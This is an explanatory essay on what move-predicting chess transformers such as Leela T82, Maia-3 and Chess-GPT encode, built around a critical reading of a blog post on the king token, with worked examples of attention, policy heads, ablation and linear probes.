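# What a Move-Predicting Chess Transformer Encodes About Pieces and Positions

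## How a transformer reads a chess position and predicts a move

A chess transformer is a neural network that takes in a chess position and, in one pass of computation, scores every possible move or one proposed move. Large language models are also transformers, but they process fragments of words, while chess transformers process squares, pieces or characters of game notation. Conventional engines such as Stockfish choose moves by searching through many possible continuations. A chess transformer can play well without searching. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained a network of 270 million parameters that reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the online platform Lichess, roughly grandmaster level. Other networks predict the move that a human of a given strength would play, even when that move is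 a mistake.

Developers gave these networks chess positions and the answers to predict, and an optimisation procedure adjusted millions of numbers until the predictions improved. Nobody programmed in human chess concepts such as a pin or an exposed king, so experiments are needed to determine whether the networks learned anything like them. Chess suits such experiments well because a few lines of code can check whether a knight attacks two pieces at once in any of a million positions.

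### One position, token by token

In one example position, White has a king on g1, a knight on f5 and a pawn on a2, and Black has a king on g8 and a queen on c6. It is White's turn, and the right move is knight to e7, which attacks the king and queen together. The king has to move, and the knight then takes the queen. The knight could also give check from h6, but the queen could then capture it along the sixth rank.

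Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, contains a transformer that turns this position into 64 tokens, one for each square, including empty squares. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes the version known as T82, which *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025) also studies. Each square's token starts as a list of mostly zeros and ones. Twelve entries give the piece on the square, six for the player to move and six for the opponent, so f5 has a 1 in the "own knight" entry and e7 has none. A few more entries hold castling rights and similar information. Another 64 record which squares some type of piece could reach from this one in a single move. T82 therefore did not discover the geometry of chess moves, which is part of its input.

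A learned linear map turns each list into a vector of 768 numbers, and 15 layers then update the 64 vectors. The numbers at a given layer are the token's activations. Each layer computes something and adds the result to the vector that was already there, which is why researchers speak of a residual stream: a running total for each square, from the raw input to the final verdict. (T82 also rescales the total after each addition, so it is not quite a plain sum.)

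A layer has two steps. The first is attention, and it consists of several attention heads working side by side, 24 per layer in T82. From every token a head computes three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. In slightly simplified form, the equations that Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, give for a head are

eᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(eᵢₘ)

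zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

The first line multiplies the query of token i by the key of token j, number by number, then adds up the products and divides the sum by the square root of the vector length d. The second line, the softmax, converts these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The third line uses these weights to compute a weighted average of the values of all tokens, which is passed to token i.

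The second step is a feed-forward network, often called an MLP, which applies the same calculation to each token separately. It can combine information already in the e7 token, but it cannot bring in information from the c6 token.

In a transformer of this kind, attention is the only step that moves information between squares, so the network relies on it to relate one square to another. A knight fork, for example, depends on the knight, its landing square and two targets, and the network has to combine information about all four in one place before it can use the fork to predict a move.

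Monroe and Chalmers found that most heads in their largest model follow the movement of a particular piece. A knight head, for example, gives high weight to squares a knight's move away. Suppose such a head gives the six squares a knight's move from e7 a score of 5 and the other 58 squares a score of 0. Since exp(5) is about 148, each of the six receives a weight of about 16 percent, and together they receive 94 percent. Three of the six squares hold the white knight (f5), the black king (g8) and the black queen (c6). One application of this head would bring information about all three pieces to e7, and the feed-forward step could then react to the combination. A network could therefore detect forks this way with little computation, but this example doesn't show whether trained networks do.

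T82 also contains a component called *smolgen*, which uses the whole board to compute an adjustment to the attention scores. Maia-3, a more recent network, has a similar component. Information still moves between squares through the attention values, but the contents of c6 can change how much e7 takes from g8. An attention map therefore does not show everything that influenced a square.

### From the final activations to a move

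After the last layer, the policy head turns 64 vectors into scores for moves. In T82, it computes two vectors for each square, one for the square as the source of a move and one for the square as the target. The score, or logit, of a move is the dot product of the source vector of the square the piece leaves and the target vector of the square it lands on. Doing this for all pairs of squares gives a 64-by-64 table of logits. The network removes the illegal moves and applies a softmax to the rest.

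The real vectors have 768 entries. With four invented entries each, the example might look like this:

| Square | Role | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| f5 (knight) | source | (2, 1, 0, 1) |
| g1 (king) | source | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| e7 | target | (3, 1, 0, 1) |
| h6 | target | (1, −1, 2, 1) |
| f2 | target | (0, 2, 2, 0) |

For the knight move from f5 to e7, the products are 6, 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 8. Monroe and Chalmers divide this sum by the square root of the vector length (√4 = 2), which gives a logit of 4. Knight to h6 gets (2 − 1 + 0 + 1) / 2 = 1, and king to f2 gets (0 + 2 + 2 + 0) / 2 = 2. If these were the only legal moves, the softmax would give 84 percent to the fork on e7, 11 percent to the king move and 4 percent to the bad check on h6. The table also contains a value of 0.5 for the illegal king move from g1 to e7, which the legality filter discards.

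If the first entry of e7's target vector were 1 instead of 3, as might happen with the black queen on another square, the fork's logit would fall from 4 to 2 and its probability to 42 percent, equal to the king move's. Changing the source vector of f5 would instead affect every knight move. Setting that source vector to zero would not rule out the knight's moves, because their logits would become 0 and the fork would keep a probability of about 11 percent. Some probability may likewise remain on a piece's moves after an experimenter "removes" its activations.

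This design affects where to look for concepts, because the logit of f5 to e7 depends only on the final vectors of f5 and e7. If the move is good because of the queen on c6, information about the queen must reach one of those two squares by the end of the last layer. During training, the gradient from that logit flows back through the same two tokens, which favours attention heads that bring relevant information to them. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the expected pattern in BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network, where the information that decides a move gathers on its source and target squares across the layers.

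This argument shows where information must end up, but not where it sits in the middle layers or how the network divides it between the two squares. It applies only to networks with this kind of policy head.

The source and target squares determine almost every chess move. Castling counts as a king move of two squares, and *en passant* as a diagonal pawn move. Promotion is the exception, since a pawn reaching the last rank can become any of four pieces. Monroe and Chalmers add a learned term for each possible piece, computed from the promotion square's vector.

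### What a token stands for in each model

The networks researchers have studied differ in their inputs, training data and outputs, so a result about the king's token in one may have no counterpart in another.

| Model | What one token is | Numbers per token | Trained to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby transformer | a piece or an empty square, plus extras; 70 to 90 per position | 128 | moves in human tournament games |
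| Leela T82 | a square; 64 | 768 | moves favoured by tree search in self-play |
| Maia-3 | a square; 64 | 1024 | moves in human blitz games |
| DeepMind 270M | a character of a position string, plus one token for the proposed move | 1024 | Stockfish's win percentage for that move |
| Chess-GPT | a character of a move list; up to 1023 | 512 | the next character in human games |
| Maia-2 | a learned map of the whole board; 8 | 1024 | moves in human rapid games |

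The hobby transformer, a private project that ran mostly on free cloud hardware, takes the position, the last few moves and both players' ratings as input. It predicts the human move correctly a little over half the time. *The king token*, a blog post by the project's author, examines the king's token. The network ends in a densely connected layer instead of a source-times-target product, so the argument about two squares would need further evidence to apply to it.

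*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3. The model's 64 tokens carry the current position and the seven before it, and every token also includes a description of both players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength in chess. The largest version has 79 million parameters and matches the human move 57.1 percent of the time. Low-rated games are far more common on Lichess, so the training procedure resampled games to make all skill levels count about equally. Leela also takes in earlier positions by default. Jenner and colleagues briefly retrained the Leela network T82 to play equally well without them, because otherwise an experiment that changed one piece would also need a made-up set of earlier positions consistent with that change.

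The DeepMind model takes a position as a string of 77 characters. Of these, 64 stand for squares, and the rest cover whose turn it is, castling rights and move counters. The first eight describe Black's back rank. In the example position they are "......k.", which means six empty squares, the black king and one more empty square. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues object that the model encodes each character's place by distance along the string, using a method called rotary position embeddings. They argue that this weakens the link between opposite corners of the board, even though bishops and queens often move along the diagonal that joins them. But Ruoss and colleagues, who built the model, report using learned position encodings, which need not weaken that link.

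Chess-GPT reads a game as text rather than as a board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained it on 16 million Lichess games written in the style of "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", with one token per character and a vocabulary of 32 characters. To continue a game legally, the network has to work out from the moves where the pieces now stand. The input has no token dedicated to each square or piece, so the network must encode any information about the board in the vectors of characters, each of which may carry information about all 64 squares. The 16-layer version still produces legal moves 99.8 percent of the time.

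*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) differs from the other models in that each of its tokens represents a map of the whole board. Twelve blocks of convolutions, operations that combine each square with its neighbours, first turn the position into eight maps of 64 numbers each, and each map becomes a token. Attention then mixes the maps with one another and brings in the players' ratings. The convolutions have already moved information between squares by the time attention begins, and no token corresponds to a single square, so it makes no sense to ask what a square's token contains.

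Monroe, Eilender and colleagues argue that square tokens suit chess best, because each vector can specialise in its own square, while a move-list model has to rebuild the whole board at every token. That is plausible, and square tokens also make the network easier to study, since a strong activation can be traced to a particular square. But their controlled comparisons only vary how the network encodes positions among square tokens. They don't test another kind of token with everything else held fixed, so the claimed advantage in playing strength has not been measured directly.

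What a network encodes depends as much on its training data as on its tokens. A network trained to imitate people benefits from encoding whatever tempts people, including threats that do not work. Leela's networks learn from games in which an earlier network played itself with the help of a tree search. At each turn, the search examined possible continuations, and the new network was trained to predict what share of the search went to each move. In the run that Monroe and Chalmers used, the search covered 600 positions per move. The training targets are therefore good moves by a strong engine's standard, and none of the data come from human games.

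The DeepMind model was trained on 15.3 billion evaluations by Stockfish 16, which spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in positions from ten million human games. The model takes a position and one move as input and returns a probability distribution over 128 ranges of winning chances. To play, it scores every legal move and picks the best, so strictly speaking it evaluates moves rather than predicting them. Its scores for illegal moves are meaningless because it was trained only on legal ones. When Ruoss and colleagues let a smaller network of this type choose among all conceivable moves in ordinary test positions, it chose a legal move 0.5 percent of the time. Chess-GPT isn't strictly a move predictor either, because it generates each move one character at a time.

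Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 to predict moves and also to identify which moves are legal, which piece the human moved or captured, and whether the move gave check. Finding a representation of "check" in its activations would therefore be weak evidence that models learn one from move prediction alone.

### Chess ideas at four levels

A check is an attack on the king, which the opponent must answer immediately. A fork is one piece attacking two or more enemy pieces at once, as the knight on e7 does. In a pin, a piece shields a more valuable one from an attacker on the same line. For example, with a white rook on e1, a black knight on e5 and the black king on e8, the knight cannot legally move. This is called an absolute pin because the piece behind is the king. A skewer reverses the order, so the more valuable piece stands in front and exposes the other when it moves away.

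Other ideas concern lasting features. A passed pawn has no enemy pawn in front of it on its own file or the files beside it. White's pawn on a2 is passed, and it is also isolated because there is no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file. An outpost is a square, usually in the opponent's half, that a friendly pawn protects and no enemy pawn can attack, which makes it ideal for a knight. King safety means how exposed a king is to attack. It depends on pawn cover, open lines and nearby attackers, but no single rule determines it, so studies measure it in different ways.

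*The king token* opens with a list of what a piece's token might encode, which can be sorted into four levels. The lowest level is what a piece can do, for example that the knight on f5 has eight moves, two of them checks. The second is tactical motifs, such as the fork on e7. The third is strategic structures, such as the passed pawn, together with general traits of a position, such as the absence of queens. The highest is broad judgements, such as king safety or the initiative, which is the ability to keep making threats that the opponent has to answer.

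The levels differ in how reliably researchers can test for them. A program can list legal moves and forks without error, and it can identify a passed pawn with a short rule. Labeling the initiative requires an engine's evaluation or an expert's opinion, so a failure to find that concept in the model may be due to faulty labels.

The levels also differ in how closely they relate to the next move. A network can hardly predict moves without the first two, while a passed pawn may influence play for thirty moves without determining any of them. This makes it hard to tell whether the network is encoding a feature of the position or just the move that feature makes likely, especially with checks. A king in check usually has to move, so large numbers on its token may reflect a likely king move rather than any notion of danger. *The king token* ultimately interprets an early result this way.

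*When does a chess transformer see a knight fork*, a study of Maia-3, includes only forks of king and queen in which the knight captures nothing on arrival and the opponent cannot capture it immediately. The move to e7 meets these conditions. Forks that target a bishop are excluded because the network might be responding to whether the bishop is defended, or to the relative value of a knight and a bishop, and the experimenter could not distinguish these responses from a response to the fork.

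### Four ways of testing for a concept

Probing means training a simple classifier, usually one that uses a weighted sum of activations, to tell from the vector of a square such as e7 whether a fork is available there. Ablation means removing or shrinking part of the computation, such as one attention head or one token, and measuring how the move probabilities change. Activation patching means running the network on a second position, such as one with the black queen on a6, where the knight no longer attacks it, and copying one activation from that run into the original run. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations to try to make the network behave as if the corresponding concept were more or less present.

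The simplest form of steering adds a multiple of a direction p to an activation x, giving x′ = x + αp, where the number α sets the strength. Karvonen takes some of these directions from trained probes. Lin and colleagues take them from a dictionary of recurring patterns in BT4's activations and scale each one by how active its pattern is in the current position. With this scaling, α = −1 subtracts exactly what the pattern contributed, which is equivalent to ablating it.

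A probe can detect information that no later layer uses. The other three methods interfere with the computation and can show an effect on the output, but that effect is also ambiguous, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change something. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a study of absolute pins in the DeepMind model, therefore compares its pin direction with a placebo direction of the same size.

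## The positions that excite the king token most

The LessWrong user p.b. built the hobby transformer, which predicts slightly more than 51 percent of human moves correctly, and published *The king token* on the forum on 28 May 2023. The post examines the king's token because, of the ideas a piece's token might encode, king safety interested p.b. most.

The method, which is standard, is to run the network on many positions, sort them by how strongly some quantity in the token responds, and look for a pattern among those at the top.

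### The direction in which king tokens differ most

The king token's 128 numbers are a lot to inspect at once. Principal component analysis reduces them to the one direction along which the tokens vary most. Let x be the king's token in one position and μ the average king token over all positions. The score of a position along a direction u of length 1 is

s = u · (x − μ)

and the first principal component is the u that gives these scores the largest variance. The score is a weighted sum of all 128 numbers. Its sign is arbitrary, so a strongly negative score counts as much as a strongly positive one.

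The positions p.b. found with the largest absolute scores all showed a king that was in check from queens or rooks and had to move. At first it looked as if the network represented king safety along the token's main axis, but p.b. soon realised that the forced king move was enough to explain the large activations.

A made-up example with two numbers per token shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the first number tracks how likely the king is to move and the second tracks its pawn cover. Four quiet positions give (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a fifth, with a forced king move, gives (10, 0). The variance is 16.4 for the first number and 0.4 for the second. The first principal component therefore points along the first number and accounts for 98 percent of the variance, and the position with the forced king move has by far the largest score. The token in this example also encodes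 pawn cover, but the first component doesn't reflect it. So p.b.'s result leaves open whether the king token encodes king safety.

### Shrinking the king token

Eight months after that disappointing first result, p.b. returned to the project with an experiment it had suggested. If large numbers on the king's token go with king moves, making them smaller should keep the king where it is. For this and all later tests, p.b. used the output of the last transformer block, just before the dense layer that predicts moves.

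In positions where the network had given king moves a probability above 10 percent, dividing the king token by 10 generally lowered that probability to less than 1 percent. Dividing by 100 lowered it further, and setting the token to zero had little additional effect.

A small calculation reproduces this pattern. A densely connected layer normally computes each move's logit by adding up contributions from all the tokens. Suppose a king move gets +5 from the king token and −2 from everything else, for a logit of 3. Suppose also that a rook move has a logit of 3 and a pawn move has a logit of 2, and that neither depends on the king token.

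| King token | Logit of king move | King move | Rook move | Pawn move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 3 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| divided by 10 | −1.5 | 0.8% | 73% | 27% |
| divided by 100 | −1.95 | 0.52% | 73% | 27% |
| zero | −2 | 0.49% | 73% | 27% |

Dividing by 10 already removes nine tenths of the king token's contribution, so the later steps have little left to remove.

Shrinking the king token was bound to have some effect, because the output layer reads that token directly and anything in it that favoured king moves would shrink too. The size of the effect was less predictable. The output layer is dense and can read every token, so the information favouring a king move could have been stored in the attacking queen's token or in the tokens for the last few moves. Most of it is evidently in the king token, even though this network lacks the kind of policy head that would force it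 there.

The experiment could have gone further with little extra work, but p.b. reports only the probabilities of king moves. In the toy table, the rook move stays about 2.7 times as likely as the pawn move throughout, because the king token contributes to neither. If shrinking the real token changed the order of the *other* moves, for example by making a defensive pawn move in front of the king less likely, the token would carry information about more than the king's own next move.

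In three sorts of position the probability of a king move fell less and stayed above 1 percent. Two of them are easy to explain, because only king moves were legal when the king was in check and had to move, or when it was the only piece its side had left. The network seems to have learned which moves are legal rather than relying on a filter, since p.b.'s early models sometimes broke the rules to win back material. In the toy example, the rook and pawn moves would be illegal and have low logits of, say, −3 and −4. Because those logits are so low, the king move's probability starts at 99.7 percent and is still 77 percent after the division by 10.

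The third exception was castling in positions where it was a very natural move. Its probability often fell by not much more than half and stayed above 20 or even 30 percent. At first p.b. thought this meant that the information about which piece moves was more spread out than expected. p.b. then thought that, because castling moves two pieces, the rook's unaltered token must supply half of the probability.

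That is plausible, although a dense layer adds logits rather than splitting probabilities in half. If castling gets +2 from the king token, +3 from the rook token and −1 from the rest, its logit is 4. Against two other moves with logits of 3 and 2, that gives it a probability of 67 percent. Dividing the king token by 10 lowers that to 25 percent, which is about what p.b. saw, and also dividing the rook token by 10 lowers it to 2 percent.

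p.b. doesn't report having tried this last step, though it is an obvious test. Shrinking both tokens should nearly eliminate castling if the rook explanation is right. If the model still predicts castling, the remaining support must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the tokens of the empty squares between king and rook. Shrinking the token of the rook that stays in its corner would be a good control.

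The explanation also depends on the architecture. Monroe and colleagues specify that Maia-3 scores castling from the final vectors of the king's starting square and its destination, so shrinking the rook's final vector in that model could not change the castling logit.

### Reading the 128 numbers one at a time

The first principal component blends all the numbers in the token, so p.b. next looked at each number separately, examining the positions where its absolute value was largest. Many of the numbers seemed to respond to a particular kind of check. The first number is highest when a queen gives check along a diagonal from the upper left of the board, such as a black queen on b6 checking a white king on g1. Others are highest when an enemy knight might give check on its next move, when Black is to move and retake a piece, when the king is sheltered on h2, or when the king blocks a protected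 black pawn. These patterns appear in most of the top positions for their number, but far from all.

A few of these positions fit the deflationary reading less well than the first component does. A king that a knight might check next move doesn't have to respond yet, and p.b. also lists the threat of checkmate among the more abstract details. This is the best sign in the post that the king token holds some information about danger, but a threatened king is also more likely than usual to move.

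Other patterns look more like simple records of the position. The output layer scores moves from particular squares, so a number that peaks for kings on h2 may just record where the king is rather than how well sheltered it is. This network also has to track whether Black is to move, because its input shows the board the same way round regardless of whose turn it is. Maia-3 has less need for such a number because it flips the board to the perspective of the player to move.

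The highest and lowest values of a number mostly went with unrelated patterns. According to p.b., this may be a difference from language models, because a very specific detail has no opposite and the negative values can therefore encode something else. Number 10 seemed to be an exception, with a knight check at the positive end and a knight that might check next move at the negative end. Other pairs were queen check and knight check, or rook check and queen check. Both checks in such a pair can occur at once, for instance after a discovered attack, but this is rare, so p.b. concluded that details sharing a number are at least very unlikely to occur together.

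Such an arrangement would be efficient, since two details that push the same number in opposite directions cancel out when both are present. It would suit a network that stores more concepts than it has numbers, which researchers call superposition. But the evidence for it is weak. If two details each occur independently in 2 percent of positions, they coincide in one position out of 2,500, so almost any two specific details will rarely occur together. The two sets of examples also cannot overlap, whatever the network encodes, because no position can have both a very high and a very low value of the same number. Testing for the arrangement would require checking whether details that share a number coincide less often than details from different numbers.

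The 128 numbers are also strongly correlated with one another. According to the post, this is because specific details often occur together systematically, which makes sense. The labels are therefore not 128 separate discoveries, since two numbers that rise and fall together may reflect the same underlying quantity.

The strongest activations came from positions with few pieces on the board, while the weakest came from typical crowded middlegames. p.b. suggests that if the token's overall length stays about the same and a sparse position has fewer notable details, each detail can take up more of that length. A token of length 12 spread evenly over 64 numbers has a size of 1.5 in each, compared with 6 if it is spread evenly over 4. The post contains no measurements of the length. If it is constant, the explanation of the first component needs a small correction, because the token of a king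 that has to move would only point more closely in one direction, without being larger overall.

The same confound as before may be a simpler explanation. Kings move far more in endgames than in middlegames, so sparse positions are also positions in which the king is likely to move.

### How far to trust the top of the list

Google researchers ran into a serious problem with this method two years earlier, in a language model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took single numbers from the model's final layer and collected the ten sentences that activated each most strongly. For number 221, each list looked convincing on its own, but the pattern changed with the source of the text. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those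 from novels described people pulling objects out of coats and briefcases.

The researchers then labelled such lists without knowing which held top sentences and which held random ones. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 single numbers (80 percent) and 27 of 33 directions chosen at random (82 percent), but for only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences (14 percent). Across the four text collections, a single number had 2.5 different patterns on average.

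Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the way the model arranges its vectors. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction have something in common. King tokens may well behave the same way. If positions with a diagonal queen check from the upper left form a cluster at the edge of the cloud of tokens, then many directions will have that cluster at their far end, and the first of the 128 numbers is just one of them. The token would still contain information about such checks, since otherwise those positions would not cluster, but the first number would be no more a unit of meaning than any of the other directions. An easy control would be to draw 128 random directions, mix their top positions with those of the real numbers, and have someone who doesn't know which is which write the labels. The experimenter should also repeat it on other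 games, such as online blitz.

Even when a pattern is real, the top positions alone often can't settle how broad its label should be. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary unit that responds to pets. All its top images show pets, but they all show animals too, so a test confined to those images gives "pet" and "animal" the same perfect score. The same problem arises with checks on a king. Suppose a number in the king token is active in three positions out of twelve, and all three show a diagonal queen check. Of the twelve positions, six show a check of some kind, and in eight the king is likely to move.

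| Label | Active positions that fit the label | Fitting positions that are active | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| diagonal queen check | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| any check | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| king likely to move | 3 of 3 | 3 of 8 | 0.38 |
| diagonal queen check in an endgame | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.33 |

The overlap is the count of positions where the number is active and the label fits, divided by the count where at least one of these is true. Looking only at top positions gives the first column, where the first three labels tie. The other columns require positions where the number is not active, and *The king token* gives no count of those.

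Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring a label. They randomly deleted half of the label's correct instances, or added wrong ones, and checked whether the score dropped as it should. Five methods passed, including this overlap measure and the ordinary correlation between label and activation. Scoring only the top inputs failed. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) uses the correlation over all inputs because the top inputs don't show what middling activations mean or whether every input that fits the label activates the unit.

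For chess, most of this is easy to fix because a program can do the labelling. Lin and colleagues also print the top positions for their patterns in Leela's BT4 network, two boards for each, but they back up their readings with rules that a computer can test. In *The king token*, p.b. labelled the positions only by looking at them. This is a good way to come up with hypotheses but not to confirm them, and p.b. presents the post as a first look. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) argues more generally that researchers seldom use such displays of examples to state a hypothesis that could turn out false.

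Four boards would test the label for the first number better than another page of top positions. If the label is right, the number should be high with a black queen on b6 and a white king on g1, and it should fall when a pawn on d4 blocks the diagonal. If it stays high when a bishop replaces the queen, the label should be "check along this diagonal". If it is just as high when a black queen on h6 checks a white king on c1, "from the upper left" should be dropped from the label.

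The study is also narrow. At the time of writing, p.b. had looked at only some of the 128 numbers, and not at the other pieces or the empty squares. All the later tests concern the network's last layer, where information about the coming move is most likely to crowd out everything else. Each layer takes in a learned weighted sum of the outputs of all earlier layers, so an estimate of king safety could appear halfway through, influence which attacking or defending move the network predicts, and be hard to find in the king's token by the end.

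### An unsafe king or a king about to move

In p.b.'s strongest examples, the king is both in danger and about to move. Telling the two apart requires positions where only one is true. These are common, because a player can answer a check by capturing the attacker or blocking the line, and sometimes the king has no legal move.

The same check can force the king to move in one position and leave it with no legal move in another. Suppose White has a king on g1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and a bishop on d3, while Black has a king on g8 and a rook giving check from e1. White's only legal move is bishop to f1. If the bishop is on c2 and the h-pawn is on h3 instead, the bishop can't block the check, and the only legal move is king to h2.

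A pair of endgames does the same for a safe king. In the first, White has a king on e4 and a pawn on a6, and Black has a king on e7 and a pawn on a7. Nothing threatens White's king, but it has to move because White's pawn is blocked. In the second, Black has no pawn and White's pawn is on a7, so the natural move is to promote.

| | King is about to move | Another piece is about to move |
|---|---|---|
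| King in check | bishop c2, pawn h3: only king to h2 | bishop d3, pawn h2: only bishop to f1 |
| King safe | pawn blocked: only king moves | pawn free to promote |

The experimenter would compute the first principal component from other games, then compare the scores of king tokens in the four cells. On the deflationary reading, the left column scores high and the right column low, and the rook's check makes no difference. If the component tracks danger, the top row scores high even when the bishop has to move. A mixture is possible too, and with many positions a regression would separate the two parts:

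s = a + b · danger + c · p

where p is the probability that the network itself gives to king moves. The interesting quantity is b, the effect of danger among kings that are equally likely to move.

Four boards would not be enough. Moving the h-pawn slightly changes the king's safety by giving it an escape square. The endgames also have fewer pieces than the positions with the rook, and p.b. activated most strongly on sparse positions. The network also takes the last few moves as input, so an invented board would need an invented history. Searching real games for positions matched on the number of pieces and on p would be better. Chess databases hold millions of tournament games with about 80 positions each, so even rare kinds of check should appear often enough.

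Check is also only one form of danger. If the rook is back on e8 and White has the bishop on c2 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2, White isn't in check, but Black threatens mate on e1. With the h-pawn on h3 instead, that threat is gone. If the king token's score differs between these two boards after allowing for p, check can't explain the difference, because White isn't in check on either. A general result would need a measure of king safety that works across thousands of positions.

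An experimenter could also avoid the confound by examining the token for the king of the side that is *not* to move. That king cannot move this turn however exposed it is, so if its token still varied with its safety, the need to move it could not be the reason. The side to move might be about to attack it, though, so the experimenter would have to match positions on the likelihood of a check instead.

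## Probes for where the pieces stand

The examples in *The king token* came from positions where one number in an activation was unusually high. A linear probe combines all the numbers in an activation, and it is trained on every kind of position, including those where the concept is absent. A basic use of probes is to test whether a network that receives only a list of moves encodes where the pieces stand.

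### Training and scoring a probe

For each square i, at a given layer, Karvonen trains a probe of the form

Pᵢ = softmax(A · Wᵢ)

Here A is the layer's activation, which has 512 numbers in Chess-GPT, and Wᵢ is a table of weights with 512 rows and 13 columns. Each column corresponds to one label for the square: empty, or one of the six kinds of piece for either side. The dot product of A and a column is that label's score, and the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. In a smaller example with two numbers and three labels, the activation might be (2, 1) and the columns (0, 1) for "empty", (1, 1) for "own pawn" and (1, −1) for "own knight". The scores are then 1, 3 and 1, and the softmax gives "own pawn" a probability of 79 percent.

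Training changes only the weights in Wᵢ, not those of the network. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games and scored them on another 10,000, none of which had been in Chess-GPT's training data. Separate test games are necessary because a probe with 6,656 weights per square can fit chance patterns in its training games.

The probe is deliberately weak and computes only a weighted sum of the network's activations. A black knight stands on c6 if one moved there and has not since left or been captured. A weighted sum of the characters in the game text can't compute this, so if the probe can compute it from the activations, the network has already done most of the computation.

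### Scores that require no knowledge of the game

At least half the squares are empty in every chess position, so a probe's high accuracy may be weak evidence that the model encodes where the pieces stand. The table shows how accurate two fixed guesses are on an opening position and on the knight-fork example, which has only five pieces.

| Guess | After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 | Knight-fork position |
|---|---|---|
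| every square is empty | 32 of 64 (50%) | 59 of 64 (92%) |
| every piece is on its starting square | 58 of 64 (91%) | 31 of 64 (48%) |

A rule that switched from the second guess to the first as the game went on, based only on the length of the text so far, would be right on more than 90 percent of the squares in both positions.

When each label is scored separately by F1, always answering "empty" gets a score of 0 for every kind of piece. A label's F1 is twice the number of correct detections, divided by the sum of the number of times the probe gives the label and the number of times the label applies. Always guessing the starting position still does well early in the game, so Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, leave out pieces on their starting squares. Excluding both these pieces and the empty squares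 lowered the F1 of a linear probe on their chess model only from 0.99 to 0.98, so the easy squares were not responsible for the high score.

Another baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. Its activations still contain some information about the latest characters and the length of the text, and a probe can use both. A third is to shuffle the labels among the positions and train the probe again. This breaks any real connection between activations and labels, so the probe's score on new games reflects how common each label is, unless information has leaked from the training games to the test games. Researchers can also train the probe directly on the network's input. The pin probe in *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* beats baselines that use an untrained network, random labels and the raw board.

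The raw board is a sensible baseline when probing for pins, but it already contains the piece locations. Leela's T82, Maia-3 and the DeepMind model all receive the board square by square, so finding a knight in their activations would show only that the network had kept part of its input. Chess-GPT receives only text such as "2.Nf3", so recovering an accurate board from its activations is evidence that the network computes piece locations from the moves.

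### The board inside Chess-GPT

Othello-GPT, a network trained on Othello moves, was a forerunner of Chess-GPT. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that linear probes for black, white and empty squares in Othello-GPT had error rates above 20 percent, while non-linear probes got as low as 1.7 percent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes worked well when the labels were changed to "mine", "yours" and "empty".

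Karvonen adopted these labels and trained one set of probes for White's moves and another for Black's. The best probe on the 16-layer network correctly identified the content of 99.6 percent of squares, compared with 74.7 percent for the untrained network. The 8-layer network reached 99.1 percent, compared with 75.0 percent for its untrained version. The probes on the 16-layer network did well on every kind of piece, with an F1 of at least 0.983 for every label, while F1 scores for pieces ranged from 0.47 to 0.67 in the untrained version.

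An accuracy of 99.6 percent per square means an average of about 0.26 wrong squares per board. At least 74 percent of the boards are therefore entirely correct, and more if the errors cluster on a few boards.

Karvonen checked 100 of the network's games and found that by the tenth turn none matched a game in the training data, so the network is not simply reciting memorised games. But the probes were tested on human games, where certain arrangements of pieces are very common. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, show how much higher a network can score on such games. They trained four kinds of network, including a transformer, to output the full position after every move. The largest versions got the whole position right, including castling rights and move counters, in at least 99.95 percent of positions from human games. In games of random legal moves, cut to the same lengths,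 they did so in between 96.6 and 99.0 percent. In random games of the original length, which run longer, even the best network reached only about 80 percent. These networks were trained to output the board and Chess-GPT was not, so its encoding of the board may well be less than 99.6 percent accurate in unusual positions.

Karvonen also trained a probe to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050, using turns 25 to 35 of game text that doesn't contain ratings. The probe was right 90.5 percent of the time on the 16-layer network. It was right 69.3 percent of the time on an untrained one, so surface features of the text contain a fair amount of information about skill. An earlier version that predicted the exact rating was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for an untrained network. That gap looks small partly because most players were rated between 1550 and 1900.

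The skill estimate affects play. Karvonen subtracted the average activation in 2,000 games by weak players from the average in 2,000 games by strong ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the network's activations. Against the weakest setting of Stockfish, roughly 1300 Elo, the network's win rate rose only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent. Subtracting a multiple of the difference instead cut it to 11.9 percent. The drop alone would be weak evidence, since almost any damage makes a network play worse, but Karvonen kept more than 98 percent of moves legal.

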